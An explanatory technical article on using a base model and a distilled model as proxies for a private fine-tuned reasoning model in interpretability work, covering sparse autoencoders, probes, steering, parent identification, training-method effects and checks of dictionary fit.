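# Base and distilled models as proxies for fine-tuned reasoning models in interpretability

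## What the method is and why researchers use proxies

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For language models, much of the work consists of finding patterns in the numbers a model computes and testing whether those patterns affect what it writes. This requires access to the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it, but companies often keep the weights of their reasoning models private. Researchers who want to understand such a model sometimes study two related public models as proxies. One is the base model that the developer started from. The other is a distilled model, which somebody else made from the same base model by training it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

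Suppose a team has a few thousand transcripts from a private reasoning model. The developer has disclosed that the model started from Llama-3.1-8B, a public Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and has released nothing else. In the transcripts, the model often stops halfway through a calculation, writes "Wait" and corrects itself. The team suspects that an internal "uncertainty" feature drives these corrections and wants to check.

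The case is invented, but the suspicion is reasonable given the results of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, a study of reasoning models. The study found internal features whose activity matches uncertainty, exploratory thinking and reflection. Amplifying them made the written reasoning 20.5% longer and raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2%.

### The models

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Llama-3.1-8B is one example.

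Reasoning fine-tuning trains a model further until it writes out long working before it answers. Developers mainly use two methods, separately or together. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Outsiders often do not know what mixture of the two a developer used.

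Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text from a stronger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B this way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base on 800,000 samples curated with its large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning stage. Researchers therefore already have two proxies, the base model and the distilled model built on it. Both have the same architecture and starting weights as the fine-tuned reasoning model being studied.

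### Activations, features and dictionaries

For every token it processes, Llama-3.1-8B carries a list of 4,096 numbers through 32 layers. Each layer reads the list and adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a second block, the MLP, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. After layer $l$ it is

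$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ encodes the token itself and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the two outputs of layer $k$. The vectors that the model computes along the way are its activations.

A feature is a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a closing bracket. Reading features off one coordinate at a time mostly fails. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and each coordinate is part of many features.

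A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. In the basic version that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, describe, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

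ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$: the smaller Llama Scope SAEs have about 32,000 features for 4,096 input dimensions. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active on this token. Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

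so the SAE has to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features at once. A larger $\lambda$ pushes harder for few features. The Top-K variant drops that second term and simply keeps the $K$ strongest features for each token. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

The loss doesn't measure what features mean, so a person or another language model labels them afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. For example, on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, GPT-4o-mini labeled feature 825 in layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B "conditional statements indicating uncertainty or alternative perspectives". The page's examples come from 128-token snippets, which are far shorter than a typical reasoning transcript.

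That label may not describe what the feature detects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of the associated tokens into passages that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the selected features still activated. An "uncertainty" feature may therefore detect words such as "maybe" and "if" rather than uncertainty itself. For a team studying corrections that begin with "Wait", the first alternative explanation to rule out is that a feature detects the word rather than the correction.

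A crosscoder extends the SAE to two models. It has one shared list of feature strengths, computed from both models' activations on the same token, and a separate decoder for each model. If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and nearly zero for the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first model. A feature can also remain after fine-tuning but become active on different inputs or with a different strength, which is called feature drift.

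### Probes and steering

SAEs find directions without being told what to look for. A probe starts from a labelled question. The team could mark the positions in its transcripts just before a self-correction, mark a matching set of ordinary positions, and train a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the activations. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write such a probe as

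$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the score into a probability and $\theta$ is the learned direction. Probes are cheap: a few hundred labelled examples will do, by Tsatsos's account. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

Steering gets at use. The researcher adds a direction $d$ to the activations while the model runs and watches whether its behaviour changes:

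$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), researchers at Alibaba's Qwen Team studied a model that had included Chinese in its answer to an English prompt. They found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer.

Steering is imprecise, though. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B with a refusal feature. Refusals rose from 68.5% to 95% on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, but also from 3.2% to 51.6% on the safe ones. With a larger $\alpha$, refusals of the unsafe prompts fell to near zero. Steering with a random feature also cut them, to 2.3%. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak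 evidence of what a feature does unless it is compared with the effect of a random direction.

### Why not study the subject itself?

Researchers usually use a proxy because nobody outside the company that owns the target model can access its internals. SAEs, probes and steering all need those internals, and a commercial interface returns text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out that these interfaces at best add log-probabilities for a handful of likely tokens, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families do not expose even those. The surrogate problem, as they call it, is determining when measurements on an open model support a claim about a closed one.

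Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models from four families a set of yes-or-no reading questions and compared how strongly each model leaned towards an answer. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72. They then compared how far the answers moved when they deleted parts of the prompt, and agreement fell to 0.45 for single sentences and 0.17 for single words. So two models can give the same answers while depending on different parts of the prompt, which is a reason for caution in using one as a proxy for the other. Much of the gap disappears when the comparison is limited to questions with the same correct answer, which suggests that 0.72 overstates how closely the models agree. The best match on sentence deletion, at 0.83, was between two 70-billion-parameter Llama models of successive versions. This gives some support to preferring close relatives as proxies, although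 the study also found that being in the same family does not guarantee a close match. It did not test SAE features or steering.

Researchers sometimes use a proxy because the model they want to study has public weights but no public sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each SAE is trained on one layer of one model, and public suites mostly cover base models. *Llama Scope* provides 256 SAEs for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, covering four sites in each of 32 layers, in two sizes. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers six base models and one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B. A small release, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, contains only an SAE for the base model, although another was trained on a fine-tuned variant.

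There are exceptions, one of which helps the team a great deal. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page lists Llama Scope R1, a suite for the distilled model in the team's pair. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University released it in February 2025. He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and said they would release the code and weights in the coming months.

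| Suite | Models | Kind of model | Coverage | Features per dictionary | Training text | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Every layer, four sites | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama (public) | He, Shu and colleagues |
| Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | Residual stream | 32K | SlimPajama and OpenR1-Math-220k | Neuronpedia |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Six base, one instruction-tuned | Every layer, residual stream | 32K to 128K | In-house pretraining data | *Qwen-Scope* |
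| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | Instruction-tuned | Three sites in every layer; for 8B, the residual stream of layers 0–8 | 16K, 65K | FineWeb-Edu (public) | He, Wang and colleagues |

The usual reason for not training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the reasoning model itself is the computing power required, and for a full suite of SAEs that is a fair reason. He, Wang and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs and between 5 and 9 billion tokens of text per model, and had finished only nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest models are hard even to run. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the company needed its own custom software to train them. Despite its title, *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1* studies a 7-billion-parameter distilled relative of R1,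 as a compromise between computing power and performance.

Saving money is a weaker reason to use a proxy when a researcher needs an SAE for only one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The release for Qwen 3.5 9B used about 50 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what the Qwen3 suite used for its smallest model. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model with 110 million tokens per SAE, though only from programming text. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained its own SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 103,000 mathematics problems. Researchers can also fine-tune an existing SAE on the activations of the model they are studying, as *Resa* (2025) does. SAEs made in these ways may be narrower or rougher than those in the big suites. Still, a researcher who has the studied model's weights and uses a base model's SAE only to save money should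 explain why a small dedicated SAE would not have been enough.

The last reason is reproducibility. A private model can change or disappear between experiments, while anyone can download the same Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint, load the same dictionary and look up the same feature number. Readers can also browse features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page without special hardware. Rebuilding that dictionary from scratch is harder because the Qwen Team trained it on in-house data. The results that others can reproduce this way are about the proxy rather than the fine-tuned model.

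### Three practices that need different access

Papers and posts use "we studied the base model's features" to describe at least three procedures, which differ in which model the researcher runs and what the researcher must already have.

*Dictionary reuse* applies the base model's SAE to the subject's activations. The researcher runs the subject on some text, records the residual stream at one layer and passes it through the SAE's encoder. This requires either the subject's weights or activations exported by someone who has them. The main advantage is that the evidence comes from the subject itself. It can show which of the base model's feature directions are active in the subject, and when. But the dictionary has no entry for a direction that arose during fine-tuning, so a new feature is either missed or represented as a mixture of old ones. An existing feature may also have a different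 meaning in the subject. Base dictionaries work well on some fine-tuned models and badly on others, so researchers need to check each pairing.

*Proxy reading* runs a proxy over text that the subject wrote. It needs only the subject's transcripts, so it is the only one of these practices the team can use. A transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if the team could run the subject over its own transcript, including the original prompt, they would recover the activations the subject had while writing, apart from rounding error. Running Llama-3.1-8B over the same transcript instead gives Llama-3.1-8B's own activations on text it might never have produced.

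The proxy is still useful. The team can check whether feature 825 of the distilled model rises in the tokens before each "Wait", and compare those places with similar calculations that passed without a correction. Tokens after the word can't serve as evidence, because the correction is already visible in the text. The team can also steer the proxy and see whether it corrects itself more often. These results would establish that a model with this ancestry can represent uncertainty at those moments, and perhaps that the representation can trigger a correction in the proxy. They would not establish that the subject model has the feature or that the feature drives its behaviour.

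*Direction transfer* finds a direction in a proxy, such as a probe's $\theta$ or a column of an SAE decoder, and applies it to the subject. The search uses only public weights, and only the last step involves the subject. Tsatsos, for example, trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them unchanged to the activations of the distilled and instruction-tuned successors. Used as a probe, a transferred direction can show that the subject's activations still separate the two classes along that direction. Used as a steering vector, it can show that pushing the activations along that direction changes what the subject writes, which is the most direct causal evidence that any method described here provides. However, steering can produce a behaviour that normally has some other cause. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may have rotated the direction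 rather than removed it.

The last step requires the model's weights, but the developer, if it agreed, could run the test privately and report the result without releasing them. The team would only need to send the direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers plus a layer index.

### Why two proxies

The team can use the base model to see what was there before reasoning training, and the distilled model to see what one public version of that training did to the same starting weights. The team could easily be misled if it used only one of them, and this danger is well documented for self-correction.

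Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on Qwen models and their DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Most features belonged about equally to the base and distilled models. Those that belonged mainly to the distilled models included features for self-reflection, in which the model writes "wait" and revises its work. When Baek and Tegmark switched off a group of features that were active on words like "wait", the distilled model became much less likely to produce those words, while the base model hardly changed. They also could not make the base model correct itself more often by steering it. They suspect that the matching feature in the base model responds only to the word "wait" itself.

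The ablation result deserves somewhat less weight because Baek and Tegmark switched off only features with a longer decoder vector in the distilled model, and removing those was bound to disturb that model more. The failed steering does not have this problem. On this evidence, a team that looked only at the base model might wrongly conclude that the uncertainty feature has nothing to do with self-correction in the distilled model.

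Using only the distilled model risks the opposite error, because its habits come from imitating DeepSeek-R1 and the private developer may have trained its model in some other way. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models towards the behaviour of reasoning models and measured how much of the performance gap this closed. For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed most of the gap. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. Tsatsos saw a similar contrast in a preliminary run. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for his base models had activations almost identical to the base (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96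 for the distilled models.

If the private model learned to reason mostly through reinforcement learning, the base model may be more similar to it; if it learned from a stronger model's transcripts, the distilled model probably is. The team does not know how the private model was trained, so it tests both proxies and looks for cross-proxy agreement, meaning the same feature result in each. But a result that holds in both proxies may not hold in the private model, because the developer's private data and rewards may have changed it in ways that neither proxy shares.

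## Choosing the base model and the distilled model

A team choosing a proxy pair should first establish the subject's ancestry, then match architecture and width, tokeniser, prompt format, size, training method and available dictionaries, in that order. This puts the mistakes that are hardest to repair roughly first. A missing dictionary can be trained with some computing time, but a wrong parent spoils every comparison between the two proxies because it mixes the effects of reasoning training with differences between two base models.

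### Finding the exact parent

A distilled model's name is an unreliable guide to its base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for mathematics, although its name suggests Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's general-purpose base model. Tsatsos checked this against DeepSeek's model card. Choosing the wrong one won't cause a software error, because the two candidates have the same number of layers and the same width. But a team that compares the distilled model with the general Qwen2.5-7B may find "new" algebra features and attribute them to DeepSeek's reasoning data, when Alibaba's mathematics training had already produced them.

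Research papers also shorten model names. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) lists the parent of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as "Qwen-1.5B", which could mean either the general or the mathematical version. Readers can check which one it is on the developer's model card.

If the weights of both models are public, the team can also check the parent by measuring the distance between them:

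$$r = \frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{child}} - \theta_{\text{parent}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{parent}} \rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights and $r$ is the size of the change relative to the size of the parent. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) found an $r$ of about 12% for a DeepSeek-R1 distillation and 15% to 16% for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of two candidate parents, the true one should give a clearly smaller $r$. The exact snapshot also matters, because two late stretches of Olmo-3's pretraining each moved the weights by 37% to 38%, more than twice as far as the later fine-tuning did.

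The table below gives exact parents for some public models, drawn from Tsatsos, Zhu and colleagues, Shiromani and *Resa*.

| Exact parent | Reasoning model | Training step between them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation |
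| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | Reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Reinforcement learning |
| Olmo-3-7B base | Olmo-3-7B Think, SFT checkpoint | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo-3-7B base | Five Olmo-3-7B RL-Zero models | Reinforcement learning |
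| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview; the Tina models | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B-Preview | Reinforcement learning |

Some rows list "supervised fine-tuning" rather than "distillation". Before using one of those models as the distilled proxy, the team should check that a stronger model wrote its training text.

### Architecture, tokeniser, prompt format and size

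A direction from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, so it can't be added to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have 3,584. *Resa* likewise requires two models to share architecture and size before an SAE from one is inserted into the other. Without that match, the team can't directly reuse dictionaries or transfer directions, and has to compare the models through feature labels or behaviour. Matching widths aren't enough, because two unrelated models can both be 4,096 wide and use those dimensions for entirely different things.

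The team can compare two models position by position only if their tokenisers, which cut text into tokens, split the text the same way. If "Wait" is one token in one model and several in the other, "the token before the correction" falls at a different position in each, and the team has to average over words or sentences instead. Tsatsos found that all his prompts tokenise identically within each of his four model families. Default settings can still cause problems. Shiromani notes that the Llama-3.1 tokeniser adds a start-of-text marker, while the Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3 tokenisers do not.

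Prompt format is easy to overlook because a base model has no chat format of its own. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied Qwen3-8B, whose template can switch its written reasoning on or off. Directions they found just before the answer in one mode did not transfer to the other, although the weights were the same. So a difference between proxies can come from the template alone. Tsatsos avoided this by giving every model raw text, which meant running the chat models outside their usual format. A team could do the same, then rerun the distilled model with its normal template to see whether the result holds.

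If the subject is much larger than any available pair, their layers no longer correspond and their behaviour may also differ. Liu and Sreedhar asked Olmo-3 models 470 questions designed to provoke errors such as ignoring base rates. The instruction-tuned model gave the tempting wrong answer 14.9% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 19.6% at 32 billion. The team should therefore confirm that the smaller proxy shows the behaviour before looking for the cause.

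### How much each training method changes a model

The training method largely determines how far a model ends up from its parent. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage and counted the weights that had changed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which they define to include training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly on a base model, kept 86% of that model's weights after more than 8,000 steps.

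These counts are partly an artefact of how the weights are stored. Developers usually use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so small updates are lost to rounding. Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows the same effect between consecutive training steps, where more than 99.4% of the stored weights stayed the same while a more precise copy inside the optimiser kept accumulating changes.

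The distance $r$ is a better guide than the count. In Shiromani's measurements, the five RL-Zero models moved 0.06% to 0.15% from their starting point, the Olmo-3 base, while the supervised stages moved the weights roughly 100 to 250 times as far. The count can make a small change look large. Mukherjee and colleagues found only 7.7% of Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged after preference training, but Shiromani measured a distance of just 0.14%.

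*ISO* (2026) compares the singular values of the weight matrices in two descendants of the same Qwen2.5-14B base, one distilled and one trained with reinforcement learning. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Distillation changed them by a relative distance of about 0.01 for most kinds of matrix and about 0.4 for the attention output matrices.

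Small changes in weights can still have large effects. Shiromani also calculated each update's leverage, which is how many times more it shifts a model's next-token predictions than a random update of the same size. Leverage was 388 to 1,508 for the RL-Zero models and about 5 for supervised fine-tuning. The total shift in predictions is roughly proportional to leverage times $r^2$. By this estimate, supervised training of the Think model shifted predictions on mixed text 100 to 200 times as much as the RL-Zero runs did. On mathematical text, it shifted them about 20 times as much as the RL-Zero run trained on mathematics. The gap is still large but much smaller in the domain where the reinforcement learning took place, which is also the domain an interpretability team would care about.

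Measurements of activations mostly agree with the contrast from Tsatsos's preliminary run. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures how far different training methods shift the main directions of variation in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Reinforcement learning shifted them least on mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracks the distance between average activations for examples with and without a given concept. Supervised fine-tuning shrank that distance for some concepts, while reinforcement learning preserved it. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for diverging from the original model fell in between.

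*The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the main counterexample, reports on a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to reason about using tools. The model's residual stream became steadily less similar to the starting model's in deeper layers. Reinforcement learning can therefore change activations noticeably, at least on inputs close to the training task. Tsatsos declines to generalise from his checkpoints, which had barely changed.

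Even the name of the training method can be misleading. Mukherjee and colleagues found that how many weights change depends mostly on how close the training text is to what the model would have written anyway. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the good solutions among those it had written itself left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The most useful question for the team to ask the developer about training is therefore who wrote the reasoning text.

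### Three family trees

Suppose training moves the subject away from the base by $u$ and the distilled model by $v$. The distance between the two children follows from

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two changes. The distilled model is nearer to the subject than the base is only if $\cos\varphi > \lVert v \rVert / (2\lVert u \rVert)$.

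In the first tree, the developer trained the subject by reinforcement learning directly on the base.

```
base model
├── reinforcement learning ────────> subject model
└── DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text ──> distilled model
```

The base is much nearer here, because with $\lVert u \rVert$ around 0.1% and $\lVert v \rVert$ around 12%, the cosine would have to exceed 60, which is impossible. A second reinforcement-learning model would not be a closer proxy than the base either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two such models are nearly at right angles in every layer, which puts the models further from each other than from their shared parent, even though the updates tend to change the same weights. In one layer that Zhu and colleagues examined, the sets of changed weights from five runs overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

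In the second tree, the subject learned from another teacher's reasoning text.

```
base model
├── another teacher's reasoning text ──> subject model
└── DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text ──────> distilled model
```

If the distilled model and the fine-tuned model differ from the base by about the same amount, the distilled model is nearer to the fine-tuned model than the base is only when the angle between the two changes is below 60 degrees. The best available evidence on these distances comes from *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, in which Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same function-calling data, changing only the random seed. They listed each model's 10,000 strongest links between SAE features that are active together, then scored the difference between pairs of models from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (no links in common).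 The fine-tuned models scored 0.057 to 0.061 against the base and 0.034 to 0.038 against one another. They were therefore nearer to one another than to the base, but not by a wide margin, even though they had the same teacher. A different teacher would presumably push them further apart. The distilled model is still the better first choice for studying features of written reasoning, since it and the fine-tuned model both learned to produce it, but the team should not expect a close match.

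Chen and colleagues also briefly trained models with GRPO, and those models were about as far from one another as from the base model. This result agrees with the first tree.

In the third tree, the developer started from the distilled model and trained it further.

```
base model
└── DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text ──> distilled model
                                     └── reinforcement learning ──> subject model
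```

The Tina developers, for example, applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was itself trained from a Qwen base model. The distilled model is much closer to the Tina models than the base model is. Zhu and colleagues found that the original distillation left only 2.8% of weights unchanged, while further reinforcement learning left 36% to 54% unchanged, even in a run of more than 3,000 steps. Comparing the base and distilled models shows what distillation changed, but not the effect of the later reinforcement learning that distinguishes the Tina models from both.

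Many developers use supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. Olmo-3 Think moved by 15% in the supervised stage, 0.04% in preference training and 0.08% in reinforcement learning. A subject with that training history belongs in the second tree. The team studying the private Llama model knows its parent but not its training method, so the team can rule out the third tree only if the developer's disclosure means that training began directly from the base.

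### Available dictionaries and ageing proxies

Available dictionaries are the last criterion because a team can train its own, but they are a good way to choose between two otherwise equal pairs. Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek distillation are the most convenient pair because each has a public suite of dictionaries. For a subject like Tina, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released an SAE for the distilled parent. Qwen-Scope covers newer base models, but the team still has to find or make a distilled model on the same base.

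The standard proxies are getting old. DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, and the Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models date from 2024. In October 2026, Tsatsos was still using these same families, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1 alongside Qwen3, and Shiromani's newest models were from Olmo-3. Age doesn't make a base model a worse proxy if the model under study descends from it. Age matters more for a distilled model, which imitates the habits of a teacher from early 2025, because a developer working later probably used a different teacher.

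Olmo-3 is the strongest of the newer options because its developers released the base model, the intermediate checkpoints and the final models. A team can treat one of these as private, predict its features from the others, and then check the predictions against the real model. A team can also make its own distilled proxy by fine-tuning the right base model on text from a more recent open model, or on the subject's own transcripts if the developer's terms allow it. Using those transcripts would make the subject itself the teacher, but a few thousand transcripts is far fewer than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used. A model that learns to copy the subject's text may also compute it differently.

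### When the developer discloses no parent

Some developers don't disclose which base model they used, and a large company may well have started from a private one of its own. The simplest step is to ask the developer, who can confirm the base model without releasing any weights. If the interface reports token counts, the team can get weaker evidence by sending unusual strings and comparing the counts with those of public tokenisers. A clear mismatch makes a candidate unlikely, but a match only narrows the search to a family, because the base, chat and distilled models in a family usually share one tokeniser.

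If the parent remains unknown, the team loses the main reason to use these proxies, that they began with the same weights as the subject. The next best design uses two pairs from unrelated families, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with their DeepSeek distillations. A feature that appears in all four models may be common among reasoning models, which gives some reason to expect it in the subject. If it appears in only one family, the team can't tell which family the subject resembles, so the result is very weak evidence about the subject.

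## Checking that a feature dictionary fits the model

A base model's sparse autoencoder still returns a list of active features with the usual labels when a researcher applies it to a fine-tuned model, or to text unlike its training data. The list doesn't show how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, so the researcher has to measure this before interpreting any feature.

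The team with the private Llama subject can run this check only on its proxies. It has three pairings to check: Llama Scope on the base model, Llama Scope R1 on the distilled model, and Llama Scope on the distilled model. The last pairing is the most likely to fail, but it would let the team compare the same numbered feature in both proxies.

### Three measurements

The number of active features per token, written $L_0$, is the easiest to compute. Over $N$ tokens it is

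$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \#\{\,i : f_i(x_n) > 0\,\}$$

Dictionaries usually come with a published $L_0$. For Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, He and colleagues trained dictionaries with $L_0$ values of 80 and 160. A much higher $L_0$ on a new model suggests that the dictionary is combining many poorly matched directions to reconstruct each activation.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

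$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting the average activation. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses FVU to track the training of a dictionary on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Many other papers report variance explained, which is $1 - \text{FVU}$ and is negative when the reconstruction is worse than the average.

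Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the layer's activations with their reconstructions, lets the model finish its computation and measures the cross-entropy loss (CE), which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}, \qquad \text{Recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

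Here $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros.

Researchers need to measure both variance explained and loss recovered. He et al. note that variance explained does not account for how reconstruction errors affect the model's later computation, and a small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Loss recovered can be very high even when the dictionary misses much of the activation.

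### Base dictionaries on chat models

Researchers who apply base dictionaries to fine-tuned models often justify this with an experiment by Kissane and colleagues (2024). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, cites the experiment when applying dictionaries for the Gemma 2 9B base model to the instruction-tuned version.

Kissane and colleagues took three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer of the residual stream (layers 16, 13 and 9 respectively). The Mistral dictionaries had about 131,000 features and the others 32,768. All the training text came from the Pile, a large public collection. They then tried each dictionary on both models of its pair, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile with no chat formatting.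 These are the results on the chat models:

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active features | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base model | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
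| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base model | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

For Mistral, the chat model's normal loss was 1.70. It rose to 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstructions and to 10.37 with zeros, so the base dictionary recovered

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

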